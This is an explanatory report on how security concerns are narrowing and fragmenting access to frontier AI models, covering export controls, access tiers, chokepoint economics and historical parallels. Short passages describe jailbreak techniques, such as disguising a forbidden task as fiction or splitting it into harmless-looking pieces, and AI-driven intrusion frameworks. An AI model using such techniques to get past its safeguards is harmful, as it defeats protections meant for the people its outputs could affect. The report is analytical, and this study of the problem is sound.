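# Restricted and fragmented access to frontier AI services under security concerns

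## How frontier AI is delivered, and what fragmented access means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer questions, look for flaws in code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build many of the strongest ones and sell access to them over the internet. Until recently, almost anyone who could pay could use the best model on sale, provided the company did business in their country. In 2026, access narrowed as companies kept some models for customers they had checked and the US government began helping to decide who could use others. Access is restricted when someone limits who may use a model or what they may use it for, and fragmented when those limits leave different groups with different services.

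### From the provider's computers to the user

In practice, a trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, loads the weights onto servers in a data centre. Users send text to those servers, which run it through the weights and send back an answer. If the model is closed, the provider keeps the file, and customers can only send text and receive answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without asking permission.

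People reach a closed model in several ways. Most use the provider's own app. Businesses often connect their software through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to send requests to another. Others buy access to the same model through a cloud platform, a company that rents out computing power and also offers models. Many users therefore do not deal with the provider directly and may not know which model they are using. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, lists sales platforms, code-management systems and autonomous agents among the places where a call to a frontier model can go unnoticed.

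This arrangement makes access unusually easy to take away. A machine tool keeps working after its maker and buyer fall out, at least until it needs parts, and nobody can recall copies of downloaded model weights. A hosted model stops working for a customer when the provider stops answering that customer's requests. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer the same day, three days after Fable 5's release. Older models stayed available, which shows that a provider can cut off one product and leave the rest of the service running.

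A provider can also watch for abuse, because every request passes through its servers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the activity to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The accounts covered all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories, from scouting a target to doing the final damage. Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail on, so the number doesn't measure how common misuse is. The bans show that a provider can detect some attackers and shut them out, which nobody can do when a model runs on the attacker's own machine.

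### Safeguards, jailbreaks and distillation

Providers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and many add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. A classifier is separate from the main model, so a provider can turn it off for one customer without building anything new. This makes it easy to offer access tiers, which are levels of service that depend on who the user is and which safeguards apply. Greenberg Traurig explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, were the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5.

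A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as presenting a forbidden task as fiction or breaking it into pieces that each look harmless. Jailbreaks undermine tiered access because vetting the users of the unguarded version achieves little if members of the public can get the guarded version to do the same things. The June order arose from concern about a possible jailbreak that would get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the problem as narrow.

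Distillation means training one model on a large number of answers from a more capable one, which developers usually collect through ordinary accounts. The resulting copy is imperfect, but it can cost far less than the original research and doesn't require access to the original model's weights. The traffic can look much like that of a heavy business customer, so the provider has a reason to care who its customers are.

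### Export controls

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers the rules for most commercial technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, exports include shipments and also the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person can release technology by talking about it or by letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals how it works. An engineer in California who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague may therefore have made an export.

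Legal status determines who counts as foreign. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to these rules, classifies citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people with asylum as US persons.

The deemed-export rule is easier to apply to blueprints than to a chatbot. Someone who queries a hosted model does not receive its weights, and whether the answer contains controlled technology seems to depend on the question. The June directive applied to access itself, whatever the answers contained. It covered "any foreign national", as quoted by RUSI, including Anthropic's own employees. Read literally, that includes green-card holders, whom the ordinary rule treats as US persons. Greenberg Traurig call the directive the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model. It also showed that sorting users by nationality is difficult in practice.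 A provider may know a customer's credit card and company but not the nationality of each person using the account, so such an order can end up stopping service to everyone.

### What people fear

Governments and providers most often cite the fear that attackers will use the models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that relied on AI. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step. Developers first wrote them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find gaps. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that the frameworks worked faster than human attackers,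 searched exhaustively, learned from failure at once and cost little to run. But they exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The agency had said much the same three weeks earlier. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, forecasts that AI will make attacks faster, larger in scale and more efficient, with little change in what attackers want. According to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, the review predicted that AI would extend existing techniques more than it would find new vulnerabilities.

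The November post raises a difficulty for access restrictions, because the NCSC pointed to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" as the source of the attackers' models. Stricter checks on customers might hinder the resellers, but they can't stop an attacker from using a model that is already downloaded. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had reported in July that open-weight models were nearing the cyber abilities of closed ones, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models. A writer at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and considers freely available models already extremely useful for attacks. On this evidence alone, the case for restricting access to frontier models would be weak.

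A better argument for it comes from what the newest closed models can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* covers tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published in December 2026. The institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in June, never did. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Without the safeguards, the result is less like what a member of the public would get from the service, but it is a fair guide to what someone could do with an unguarded tier or a stolen copy. Much then depends on the catch-up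 lag, the time before models that anyone can obtain reach the same level.

Copying is a separate worry, and its two forms call for different defences. Distillation relies on customer access, so checks on customers can slow it. Theft of the weights bypasses those checks, and the thief could run the model without the provider's classifiers or bans. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below level 3 of a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said this was well below what protection against a state like China requires. Anthropic had conceded in August that its defences were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Keeping a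 model unreleased does not prevent theft either, if the servers that hold it are no better defended.

People outside the United States also fear coming to depend on a service that a foreign government can stop. RUSI reads the June cut-off as showing that allied users could lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wished. A hosted model is, almost by construction, a chokepoint, meaning a point in a network whose controller can cut others off. Restrictions feed this fear even when they are a sensible response to attackers and copiers, because each new limit reminds the people it excludes that someone else controls their access. Some may withdraw from a shared service, wholly or in part. RUSI objects to access tiers when outsiders cannot see the criteria and those excluded cannot appeal, but it does not object to tiers as such and accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting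 experts.

### What counts as fragmentation

The word comes from arguments about the internet, which grew louder after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013 led governments to think about keeping data at home. Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum, tried to settle what people meant by it. They started from a picture of the unfragmented internet, on which any device can exchange data with any other willing device and the same action gives the same result everywhere. They then distinguished three ways of falling short:

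- Technical fragmentation consists of conditions in the underlying infrastructure that stop systems from working together fully and consistently.
- Governmental fragmentation consists of laws and other state measures that "constrain or prevent certain uses" of the internet, whether people want to publish information, pass it on or look it up.
- Commercial fragmentation consists of business practices with the same effect.

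Technical fragmentation mostly affects the network itself, while governmental and commercial fragmentation mostly affect what people do on it. Nearly all limits on frontier AI are governmental or commercial. Someone whom a provider refuses to serve can usually still load the provider's home page, because the network itself is not fragmented. The governmental and commercial kinds also overlap in practice. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol at the US administration's request.

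The 2016 definitions are too broad to apply to AI unchanged, though. They treat fragmentation as a departure from an ideal internet where nobody needs permission to build or use anything. Closed AI models have always required a provider's permission and come with its rules, and every acceptable-use policy "prevents certain uses", so all of these models would count as fragmented. Under a narrower definition, fragmentation of AI access is the division of a formerly common service into parts whose users differ in what they can reach, for reasons other than price or demand.

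Price differences do not count as fragmented access, since anyone can buy the more expensive plan. Neither does ordinary staged release, in which a provider starts with a small group to find faults and then widens access on its own schedule. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. A staged release becomes fragmentation when the later stages never arrive, or when a security judgement about who people are determines when they get access. The release of GPT-5.6 Sol met the second condition in June, although OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and expected broader availability within weeks.

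A model that refuses one topic to everyone is harder to classify. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that on 5 December 2026 the two companies said they were speeding up safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from attacking the cryptography that protects the internet. Drake and colleagues' commercial definition seems to cover this practice because it prevents a use, but the narrower definition does not, because all users lose the same thing. If the companies later lifted the block for approved cryptographers, access would differ between users and so become fragmented.

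Whether a month's delay in releasing a model to one region counts as fragmented access depends on the reason. If the provider was waiting for translations or more servers, the delay is part of a staged release. If it was waiting for a regulator or a security review, the delay counts as fragmented access, because the region's users had a different service for that month because of where they live. Drake (2017) stresses that fragmentation is a matter of degree, and the 2016 paper grades it by duration, intention, depth of impact and whether it does harm or good. A month's delay is trivial for a writing assistant, but for a tool that finds security flaws in software, it could leave one region's defenders behind while attackers elsewhere already have the tool.

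Drake and colleagues' grading also keeps the word "fragmentation" neutral. They distinguish people who wall themselves off, as a firm does with a firewall, from people whom others wall off without their consent. A defence ministry that runs a model on its own closed network belongs to the first group, and the customers who lost access to Fable 5 belong to the second.

### A scale of restriction

Restrictions can be set in order by how many people remain able to use the model.

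| Level | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Anyone who downloads the weights or opens an account | Fable 5 at its launch |
| Identity checks | Anyone who proves who they are | A service that requires an identity document |
| Vetted users | People or organisations that the provider approves for a purpose | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Government-selected users | Organisations approved with a government's involvement | GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 |
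| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | A model that its developer has not released |

Open access can mean an account, which the provider can close, or a downloaded model, which nobody can recall. An identity check establishes only who someone is, while vetting also involves judging whether that person should have the capability. Providers make that judgement through trusted access programmes, which give approved users abilities that the public version blocks. At the next level, a government helps choose which organisations get access. US policy has called these organisations "trusted partners" since June 2026.

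A model can be offered at several levels of access at once, with a guarded version for the public and an unguarded one for a few users, and access can be tightened or loosened quickly. Mythos 5 went from limited release to no customers on 12 June, then returned two weeks later for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

Internal use is the hardest level to observe because outsiders may not know that a model exists. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the oversight of such models by the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, to "a secret regulatory regime". *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises that reporting, says the administration has already rejected or pulled back several models.

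## What theory predicts about exclusion from a shared service

### Serving, vetting or refusing a customer

A provider that worries about misuse can serve a customer without checks, check the customer first, or refuse service. If it cares only about its own finances, it weighs what the customer pays against the cost of any checks and the expected cost of a disaster (its cost multiplied by its probability).

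Here is an invented example. A misuse disaster would cost the provider $1 billion. Each unvetted customer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in any year, and each vetted customer a 1 in 10 million chance. Vetting costs $2,000 per customer per year. The expected yearly cost of a disaster is therefore $10,000 per unvetted customer and $100 per vetted customer. The table gives the provider's yearly gain or loss on two customers.

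| Provider's choice | Bank paying $1 million | Small user paying $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve openly | $990,000 | −$9,500 |
| Vet, then serve | $997,900 | −$1,600 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

The provider vets the bank and turns the small user away, even though the two are equally dangerous. Vetting and the remaining risk cost $2,100 per customer, which is about 0.2 per cent of the bank's bill but more than four times the small user's. Fixed vetting costs therefore fall hardest on small users. A cheaper check would help them far more than a more accurate one. Even a perfect check would save the provider only another $100, but the provider would admit the small user if vetting cost less than $400.

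If a disaster cost only $10 million, the provider would serve both customers without checks and make $999,900 on the bank and $400 on the small user. The small user stops being worth serving once a disaster costs more than $50 million, while the bank faces no checks until the cost passes about $202 million. So as models become more dangerous, small users can lose access before large ones face any checks.

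*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) is more hopeful about vetting. It argues that the business case for verifying users grows as models learn more that is useful to both specialists and attackers, because serving specialists becomes more valuable and misuse more harmful. This holds for customers like the bank. But the paper concedes that checks based on professional certificates could exclude legitimate researchers in countries where nobody issues them, and it suggests manual approval in the meantime. Manual approval is expensive, which brings back the small user's problem. Bankers call it de-risking when they drop a whole class of customers because checking each one costs more than it brings in. Many have done this in correspondent banking, the business of handling payments for foreign banks.

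A provider's costs and benefits can also differ from society's. If the provider would pay for only one per cent of a $1 billion disaster, it would count the disaster as a $10 million loss and serve everyone openly, which is an argument for legal liability or government rules. On the other hand, the small user might be a volunteer who maintains software that millions of people run, and the $500 fee doesn't measure what those people lose if the volunteer can't check the software for flaws. The calculation also assumes that each refusal prevents harm, although a refused attacker may use another model.

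### Network effects

A service has network effects when each user benefits from others using it. A telephone is useless to the only person who owns one, and banks join a payment system because other banks have joined it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how this draws newcomers to the largest network and keeps them there. Someone who dislikes Facebook may stay because leaving alone means losing touch with the people who remain. A rival network has to be better and also attract many users at about the same time.

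One departure can cause others in the same way. Suppose ten firms use a payment system that is worth $1 a day to each firm for every other member, so each gets $9 a day. Nine of them have alternatives worth $8.50, $7.50 and so on down to $0.50, so they all stay. A government then orders the tenth firm off the system. Membership is now worth $8 to each remaining firm, so the firm with the $8.50 alternative leaves. That reduces the value to $7, so the firm with the $7.50 alternative leaves too, and so on until nobody is left. In practice, a wide enough gap between two firms' alternatives would stop the collapse. Even so, the operator of such a network has a strong reason to hesitate before excluding anyone.

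Users of frontier AI services, by contrast, gain little from each other. A bank that uses a model to review its code gets the same answers whether or not a hospital uses that model. Suppose the ten firms bought an AI service worth $9 a day to each of them regardless of who else used it. If the provider excluded one firm, it would lose that firm's fees and some goodwill. The other nine would lose no connections and would have little reason to leave, unless they thought they might be excluded next.

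Size still helps a provider, because fees from many customers pay for research and data centres, and programmers write tools for the models that most people use. But these advantages don't make customers depend on one another. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite a leaked 2023 Google memo saying that AI developers had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped one from overtaking another.

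When network effects are weak, a provider, or a government that gives it orders, loses little by excluding users, because the service works as well as before for everyone who remains. Excluded users are also harmed less, because they can switch to another model without persuading anyone else to switch, provided that a good enough model exists and its provider will accept them.

### Weaponized interdependence

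Farrell and Newman wanted to explain how governments turn commercial networks into instruments of power. Their term for it is "weaponized interdependence", which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The process starts innocently. Companies looking for efficiency build networks in which most of the traffic passes through a few hubs, and many of those hubs are in the United States. A government with authority over a hub can then do two things with it:

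- It can watch. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The government learns what its rivals are doing from the traffic that passes through the hub.
- It can cut others off, or threaten to. This is the chokepoint effect, and it works because a hub is very efficient to use and very hard to avoid.

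Both effects require more than size. The network must have a few hubs that are hard to bypass, and the government must have physical or legal control over them, as well as laws and agencies that let it use that control. In Farrell and Newman's account, the oil market does not meet the first condition because it has too many sellers to offer a single point of control. The internet met only some of the conditions. American companies ran many of its hubs, and the US government collected enormous amounts of data from them. But it did not cut other countries off, because it had no legal means of making internet companies do so and because several administrations thought an open network served American interests better. In financial messaging, where banks send each other payment instructions through the SWIFT network, the United States could both watch others and exclude them as long as its European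 allies agreed.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply this framework to frontier AI, though they say the hub is "a handful of products" and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. The United States clearly has jurisdiction over the largest American providers. It was less clear whether it had suitable legal tools until the June order against Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares the resulting power to China's over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz.

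The panopticon effect could matter at least as much as the power to exclude. Requests to a model can contain source code, legal drafts and business plans, so a government able to inspect them would learn a great deal about foreign companies and ministries. Exclusion also limits surveillance, because a government that has cut someone off can no longer see what they ask.

If a frontier model is a product and not a network, its provider's power must come mainly from how hard the product is to replace. Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, discusses a similar case, the Dutch company ASML, in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*. ASML is a chokepoint in chip production because no other firm can build its most advanced machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. This kind of power fits an older idea that *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) traces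 to the economist Albert Hirschman. He held that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how well it could find substitutes if the trade stopped.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), discussing the supply chain for chips, lists other factors besides market share: the cost of switching, the time it takes to test and approve a new supplier, the size of inventories and the time needed to build new capacity. A company that uses hosted AI can often switch its software to a different model fairly quickly, but it cannot stockpile a service that runs on someone else's computers. Building a leading model is also becoming more expensive, with costs growing two to three and a half times a year by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate.

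Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, express the same idea mathematically. If a foreign firm would earn V with access to the dominant country's service and V₀ with the best alternative, it will accept demands that cost it up to V − V₀ and refuse any that cost more. The dominant country can therefore gain power by improving its own service or by making the alternatives worse.

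This kind of power rises slowly at first, then steeply as one country approaches full control of a market. In a simplified version of their formula, where buyers are moderately willing to switch suppliers (an elasticity of substitution of 2), losing suppliers who hold a share s of the market multiplies the effective price by 1/(1 − s). Losing half the market doubles the price, losing 85 per cent multiplies it by 6.7, and losing 95 per cent multiplies it by 20. If rivals grew from 5 to 15 per cent of the market, the price after a cut-off would therefore be two-thirds lower. If frontier AI behaves similarly, a fairly small independent supplier could greatly weaken the chokepoint, as long as its model is good enough for the work.

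### How many gatekeepers there are

The number of companies that sell frontier models matters less to an excluded user than the number of separate decisions about who may use them. Suppose, to invent some figures again, that each provider refuses a certain user with probability 0.3 and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.3 multiplied by itself once for every provider:

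| Who decides | Three providers | Ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider independently | 0.027 | about 0.000006 |
| One order that binds them all | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Total exclusion is almost impossible with ten independent providers, but under one binding order the chance is 0.3 however many companies there are. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, states the rule that a single foreign-controlled channel gives its controller a chokepoint, but that nobody has one when there are several channels. By that rule, five American providers count as several channels if they set their own policies, but as one if the US government gives them all the same order. A second supplier under the same government protects a foreign customer against a provider's mistake or bankruptcy, but not against an order from that government.

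Even a little shared decision-making removes most of the protection that comes from having several providers. Suppose a common blacklist excludes the user with a probability of 10 per cent, and the providers otherwise decide separately, so that each still refuses the user 30 per cent of the time overall. The chance that all of them refuse is then about 11 per cent with three providers and just over 10 per cent with ten, and adding more providers can't bring it below 10 per cent.

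Independence is also a strong assumption. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in hiring and lending, where many firms may screen applicants with the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the concern that an applicant rejected by the shared algorithm could be shut out of the whole market. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives one reason firms share algorithms, namely that few organisations can afford to build their own screening system. Firms can also make the same mistakes while using separate systems. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that the results of separately deployed systems tended to be correlated, and that improving the individual models did little to change this. Shared training data and components are among the proposed explanations. AI providers that bought identity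 checks from the same company, or copied each other's lists of risky countries, could easily produce the same pattern.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry that shared hiring algorithms leave more people without work is overstated. If there are 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Sharing an algorithm changes who misses out, but not how many. If every firm instead hires anyone who scores above a fixed mark, separate tests let more people through, because an applicant who fails one may pass another.

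Access to ordinary AI accounts is closer to selection by a fixed mark than to competition for a fixed number of places. A provider can usually accept one user without displacing another, so separate decisions by providers should leave fewer people without any access than a single shared decision would. Hedden and Raghavan's objection applies better to a scheme that limits a powerful model to, say, fifty organisations. They also point out that discrimination is easier to find and correct when every outcome depends on one ranking. A single government list could likewise offer one place to appeal, but only if those on it know about it and have a right to challenge it.

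Attackers benefit from the same arithmetic. If ten providers each independently stop a given attacker 90 per cent of the time, the attacker gets past at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time. With a shared decision of the same accuracy, that falls to 10 per cent. Pooling information about known attackers therefore makes sense where the evidence is strong. But where a decision rests on nationality or weak suspicion, pooling means that anyone wrongly excluded by one provider is excluded by all of them.

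This assumes that the providers sell roughly equal models. If only one model can find a certain kind of software flaw, a defender who needs that ability depends on that model's provider for access, even if many other companies sell chatbots.

### Whether exclusion wears out the chokepoint

The main counter-theory holds that excluding people from a service creates demand for substitutes. Farrell and Newman predicted in 2019 that states would stay in a network only while the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and that the more a powerful state exploited its position, the more others would try to escape. Before the First World War, Germany developed wireless in response to Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables. When the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman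 expected change to come fastest if America's allies lost confidence, because allies are the most likely to be able to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski saw the same pattern in the search for other suppliers that followed the June order, and conclude that coercion encourages users to leave and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

In a model by Clayton and colleagues, governments first decide how much to support a home-grown alternative and how far to restrict the foreign service. The dominant country then threatens to withdraw its service unless its demands are met, and firms in the other countries accept or refuse. Governments foresee that the dominant country will demand nearly all the benefit of using its service. They also know that the local alternative improves with use, and that using the foreign service holds it back. In the simplest version of the model, every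 government therefore bans the foreign service, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had made threats. Clayton and colleagues call this a fragmentation doom loop.

They intend that result to be extreme. Their fuller model produces a tendency towards fragmentation, but they think countries could get much of the security they want with little fragmentation, because power is so sensitive to the last few per cent of a market. The logic also weakens when local use does not improve the local alternative. In that case, if prices stay fixed, the best policy in the model is to do nothing. Whether local use improves the local alternative is an open question for AI. Local customers bring a national developer revenue and experience, but they don't make its model more useful to each other the way members of a payment system do.

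In the model, a dominant country can gain power by committing to limit its threats, because other countries then invest less in reducing their dependence on it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues similarly, though without a formal model, that American leverage in AI will last only while the capability gap is large and the terms of dependence are credible. Such a commitment is harder to make when a government restricts access out of fear of misuse, because it cannot know in advance which new capability will alarm it. It could still commit to giving notice, publishing its criteria and hearing appeals.

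Whether local AI is worth its extra cost to a customer depends partly on how likely the customer thinks a cut-off is. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI can cost 10 to 30 per cent more, and calls the difference an insurance premium. A hypothetical company might spend $1 million a year on AI and stand to lose $2 million if its model disappeared for a few weeks. Paying an extra $100,000 a year would make sense if the company put the yearly chance of a cut-off above 5 per cent, and paying an extra $300,000 would make sense above 15 per cent. This assumes that the local model is as good and that nothing else can interrupt it. If the local model is noticeably worse, the real premium is much higher.

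Experience with other chokepoints suggests that users can escape quickly when an alternative is already partly built. Froman, in *America is risking its biggest asset*, cites figures showing that about 40 per cent of the Gulf's crude oil now avoids the Strait of Hormuz, up from 17 per cent before the war with Iran. Gulf states could expand pipelines and ports they already had. Leaving takes longer where network effects discourage it. Mint's *Hormuz is just one of many chokepoints* quotes a prediction by Edward Fishman, who wrote a 2025 book on the subject, that the present age of economic warfare will end over a decade or so as chokepoints loosen. Dependence on frontier AI could loosen faster because customers can leave one at a time, or more slowly because substitutes have to keep up with an advancing frontier. Satellite navigation did not have this problem, because other countries' versions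 of GPS were good enough for most purposes once they were built.

Excluded countries may also have chokepoints of their own. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman describe the United States as discovering what it is like to be the target of such pressure. American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan and on ASML's machines from the Netherlands, so a government that loses access to a model might retaliate instead of building its own. The threat of retaliation could preserve access even without a substitute, which neither simple theory predicts.

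Some observations would help to decide between a chokepoint that lasts and one that wears out:

| What to observe | Sign that the chokepoint lasts | Sign that it is wearing out |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who lose access and get it back | They return and drop their backup supplier | They return but keep paying for the backup |
| Customers who never lost access | They carry on as before | They diversify after seeing others cut off |
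| The gap between restricted models and available ones | It stays wide on tasks that matter | It closes, especially after new restrictions |
| Money spent on national AI projects | It produces models that few people choose | It produces models that people choose without a subsidy |

Growth in the use of alternatives is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also switch to save money. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. It cites this in arguing that American chip controls sped up the competition they were supposed to hold back. But much of the rise could reflect low prices, and the share measures text processed, so cheap bulk work counts heavily.

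The June order allows a better comparison. American and foreign customers lost Fable 5 on the same day, and both could see what the alternatives cost, but only the foreign customers had reason to fear losing access again because of their nationality. If foreign firms moved to other suppliers faster than similar American firms in the following months, price would be a poor explanation. If both groups moved at the same rate, or neither moved, that would be evidence against the substitution theory.

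## Gradual withdrawal in networks with many operators

No single operator runs the web, email or the network of banks that pass on each other's foreign payments. Thousands of operators each decide whom to deal with, and network effects give them a reason to stay connected. Operators in all three have still cut others off over security concerns, as the US military did on ARPANET, the internet's main predecessor. These cases give some idea of how far a shared service can close when no one has the authority to shut it.

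### The military leaves the ARPANET

By the early 1980s the ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network, linked universities and contractors with military bases. Anyone who got hold of an account at one site could try to log in at the others. Defense officials worried about intruders, so in 1983 they moved the military sites to a separate network, MILNET, for the department's unclassified traffic. Of the ARPANET's 113 nodes (the switching computers that connected sites to it), 68 went to MILNET and 45 stayed with the researchers. The two networks used very similar technology, and gateways between them still relayed email, but the military no longer had open connections to the universities.

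The separation was incomplete. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself between machines by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords. It reached computers on both networks and made many of them unusable by running too many copies of itself. The commonly cited figure of 6,000 infected machines, a tenth of the internet, was a guess.

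Many sites disconnected from the network overnight, and the next day the Defense Communications Agency, which ran MILNET, closed its gateways to the ARPANET. The closure stopped the worm from crossing between the two networks, but disconnected sites stopped receiving the fixes that programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere were emailing. The agency reopened the gateways within days.

Firewalls, which are computers at the edge of a network that pass only approved kinds of traffic, lasted longer, and companies and universities made them routine over the next few years. Bill Cheswick, who built one for AT&T, described the result in 1990 as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center".

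MILNET never merged back into the public network. It became NIPRNET in the 1990s, and by 2010 it had grown faster than the Defense Department could monitor. The department spent $10 million that year on mapping its own network, partly to find unauthorised users. Separating a network evidently doesn't ensure that its operator knows who is using it, and a closed AI service with many approved users could have the same problem.

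### Email

Email began with hardly any barriers. In the early 1990s a typical mail server was an open relay, which forwarded messages from anyone to anyone, because that helped mail get through on unreliable links. Spammers found that they could send one message to a stranger's server and have it forwarded to thousands of recipients.

Administrators began to close their relays, and from 1997 shared blocklists put pressure on those who had not. The Mail Abuse Prevention System, which the engineer Paul Vixie helped to found, published the addresses of machines that sent or relayed spam, and mail servers that subscribed to the list refused all mail from them. Much of the internet could therefore reject mail from an operator who left a relay open. Within about a decade, open relays went from being the norm to being rare. Servers were still separately owned, but many owners let a few list-keepers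 decide whose mail to refuse, so a listing worked much like the common blacklist that makes separate providers refuse the same user. Lists that covered whole ranges of addresses also blocked innocent customers of the same hosting company.

The largest mailbox providers later set their own terms. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove that their messages come from the domain they name, to offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail and to keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Google counts anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses as a bulk sender. It reported that its users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 per cent. The drop reflects both spammers and legitimate senders giving up, as well as senders fixing their settings.

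Meanwhile, fewer organisations run their own mail. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu et al., 2021) identified which companies handled incoming messages for large samples of internet domains between 2017 and 2021. It found that a few providers, led by Google and Microsoft, had a dominant and growing role. Filtering probably contributed, because a new mail server has no reputation and large providers may treat its messages as spam. But Google and Microsoft also sell a cheap and convenient service, and the measurements can't separate the two causes.

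No large email provider has gone back to trusting unknown senders by default, although a sender can get off a blocklist by fixing the fault. The requirements are public, and anyone who meets them can still write to nearly everyone. That makes email a fairly mild case, and it suggests that published criteria do much to limit the damage of a restriction.

### Correspondent banking

A bank in a small country sends dollars overseas through a correspondent, a larger bank that holds an account for it and passes the payment on. If the correspondent closes the account, the local bank's customers may struggle to pay for imports or receive money from relatives abroad.

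Heavy penalties helped to start the withdrawal. HSBC agreed to pay American authorities about $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures to stop money laundering, and BNP Paribas nearly $9 billion in 2014 over breaches of sanctions. Every large bank then had reason to look again at the banks it served. The Bank for International Settlements' *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020) describes how correspondents became less willing to take on new customers and then reduced their numbers selectively or left the business. (The Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based bank for central banks, shares its initials with the American export-control office but has no connection to it.)

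Its economists could measure the withdrawal because most of these payments produce a message on the SWIFT network. For each pair of countries, they counted only the banks that had sent or received payment messages, which excluded accounts that were open but unused.

Several bodies have published totals from such data:

| Period | Fall in active correspondents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2011 to end of 2016 | 6% | Financial Stability Board |
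| 2011 to end of 2017 | 23% for dollar payments, 20.8% for euro payments | ABA Banking Journal |
| 2011 to 2020 | About 25% | WOCCU |

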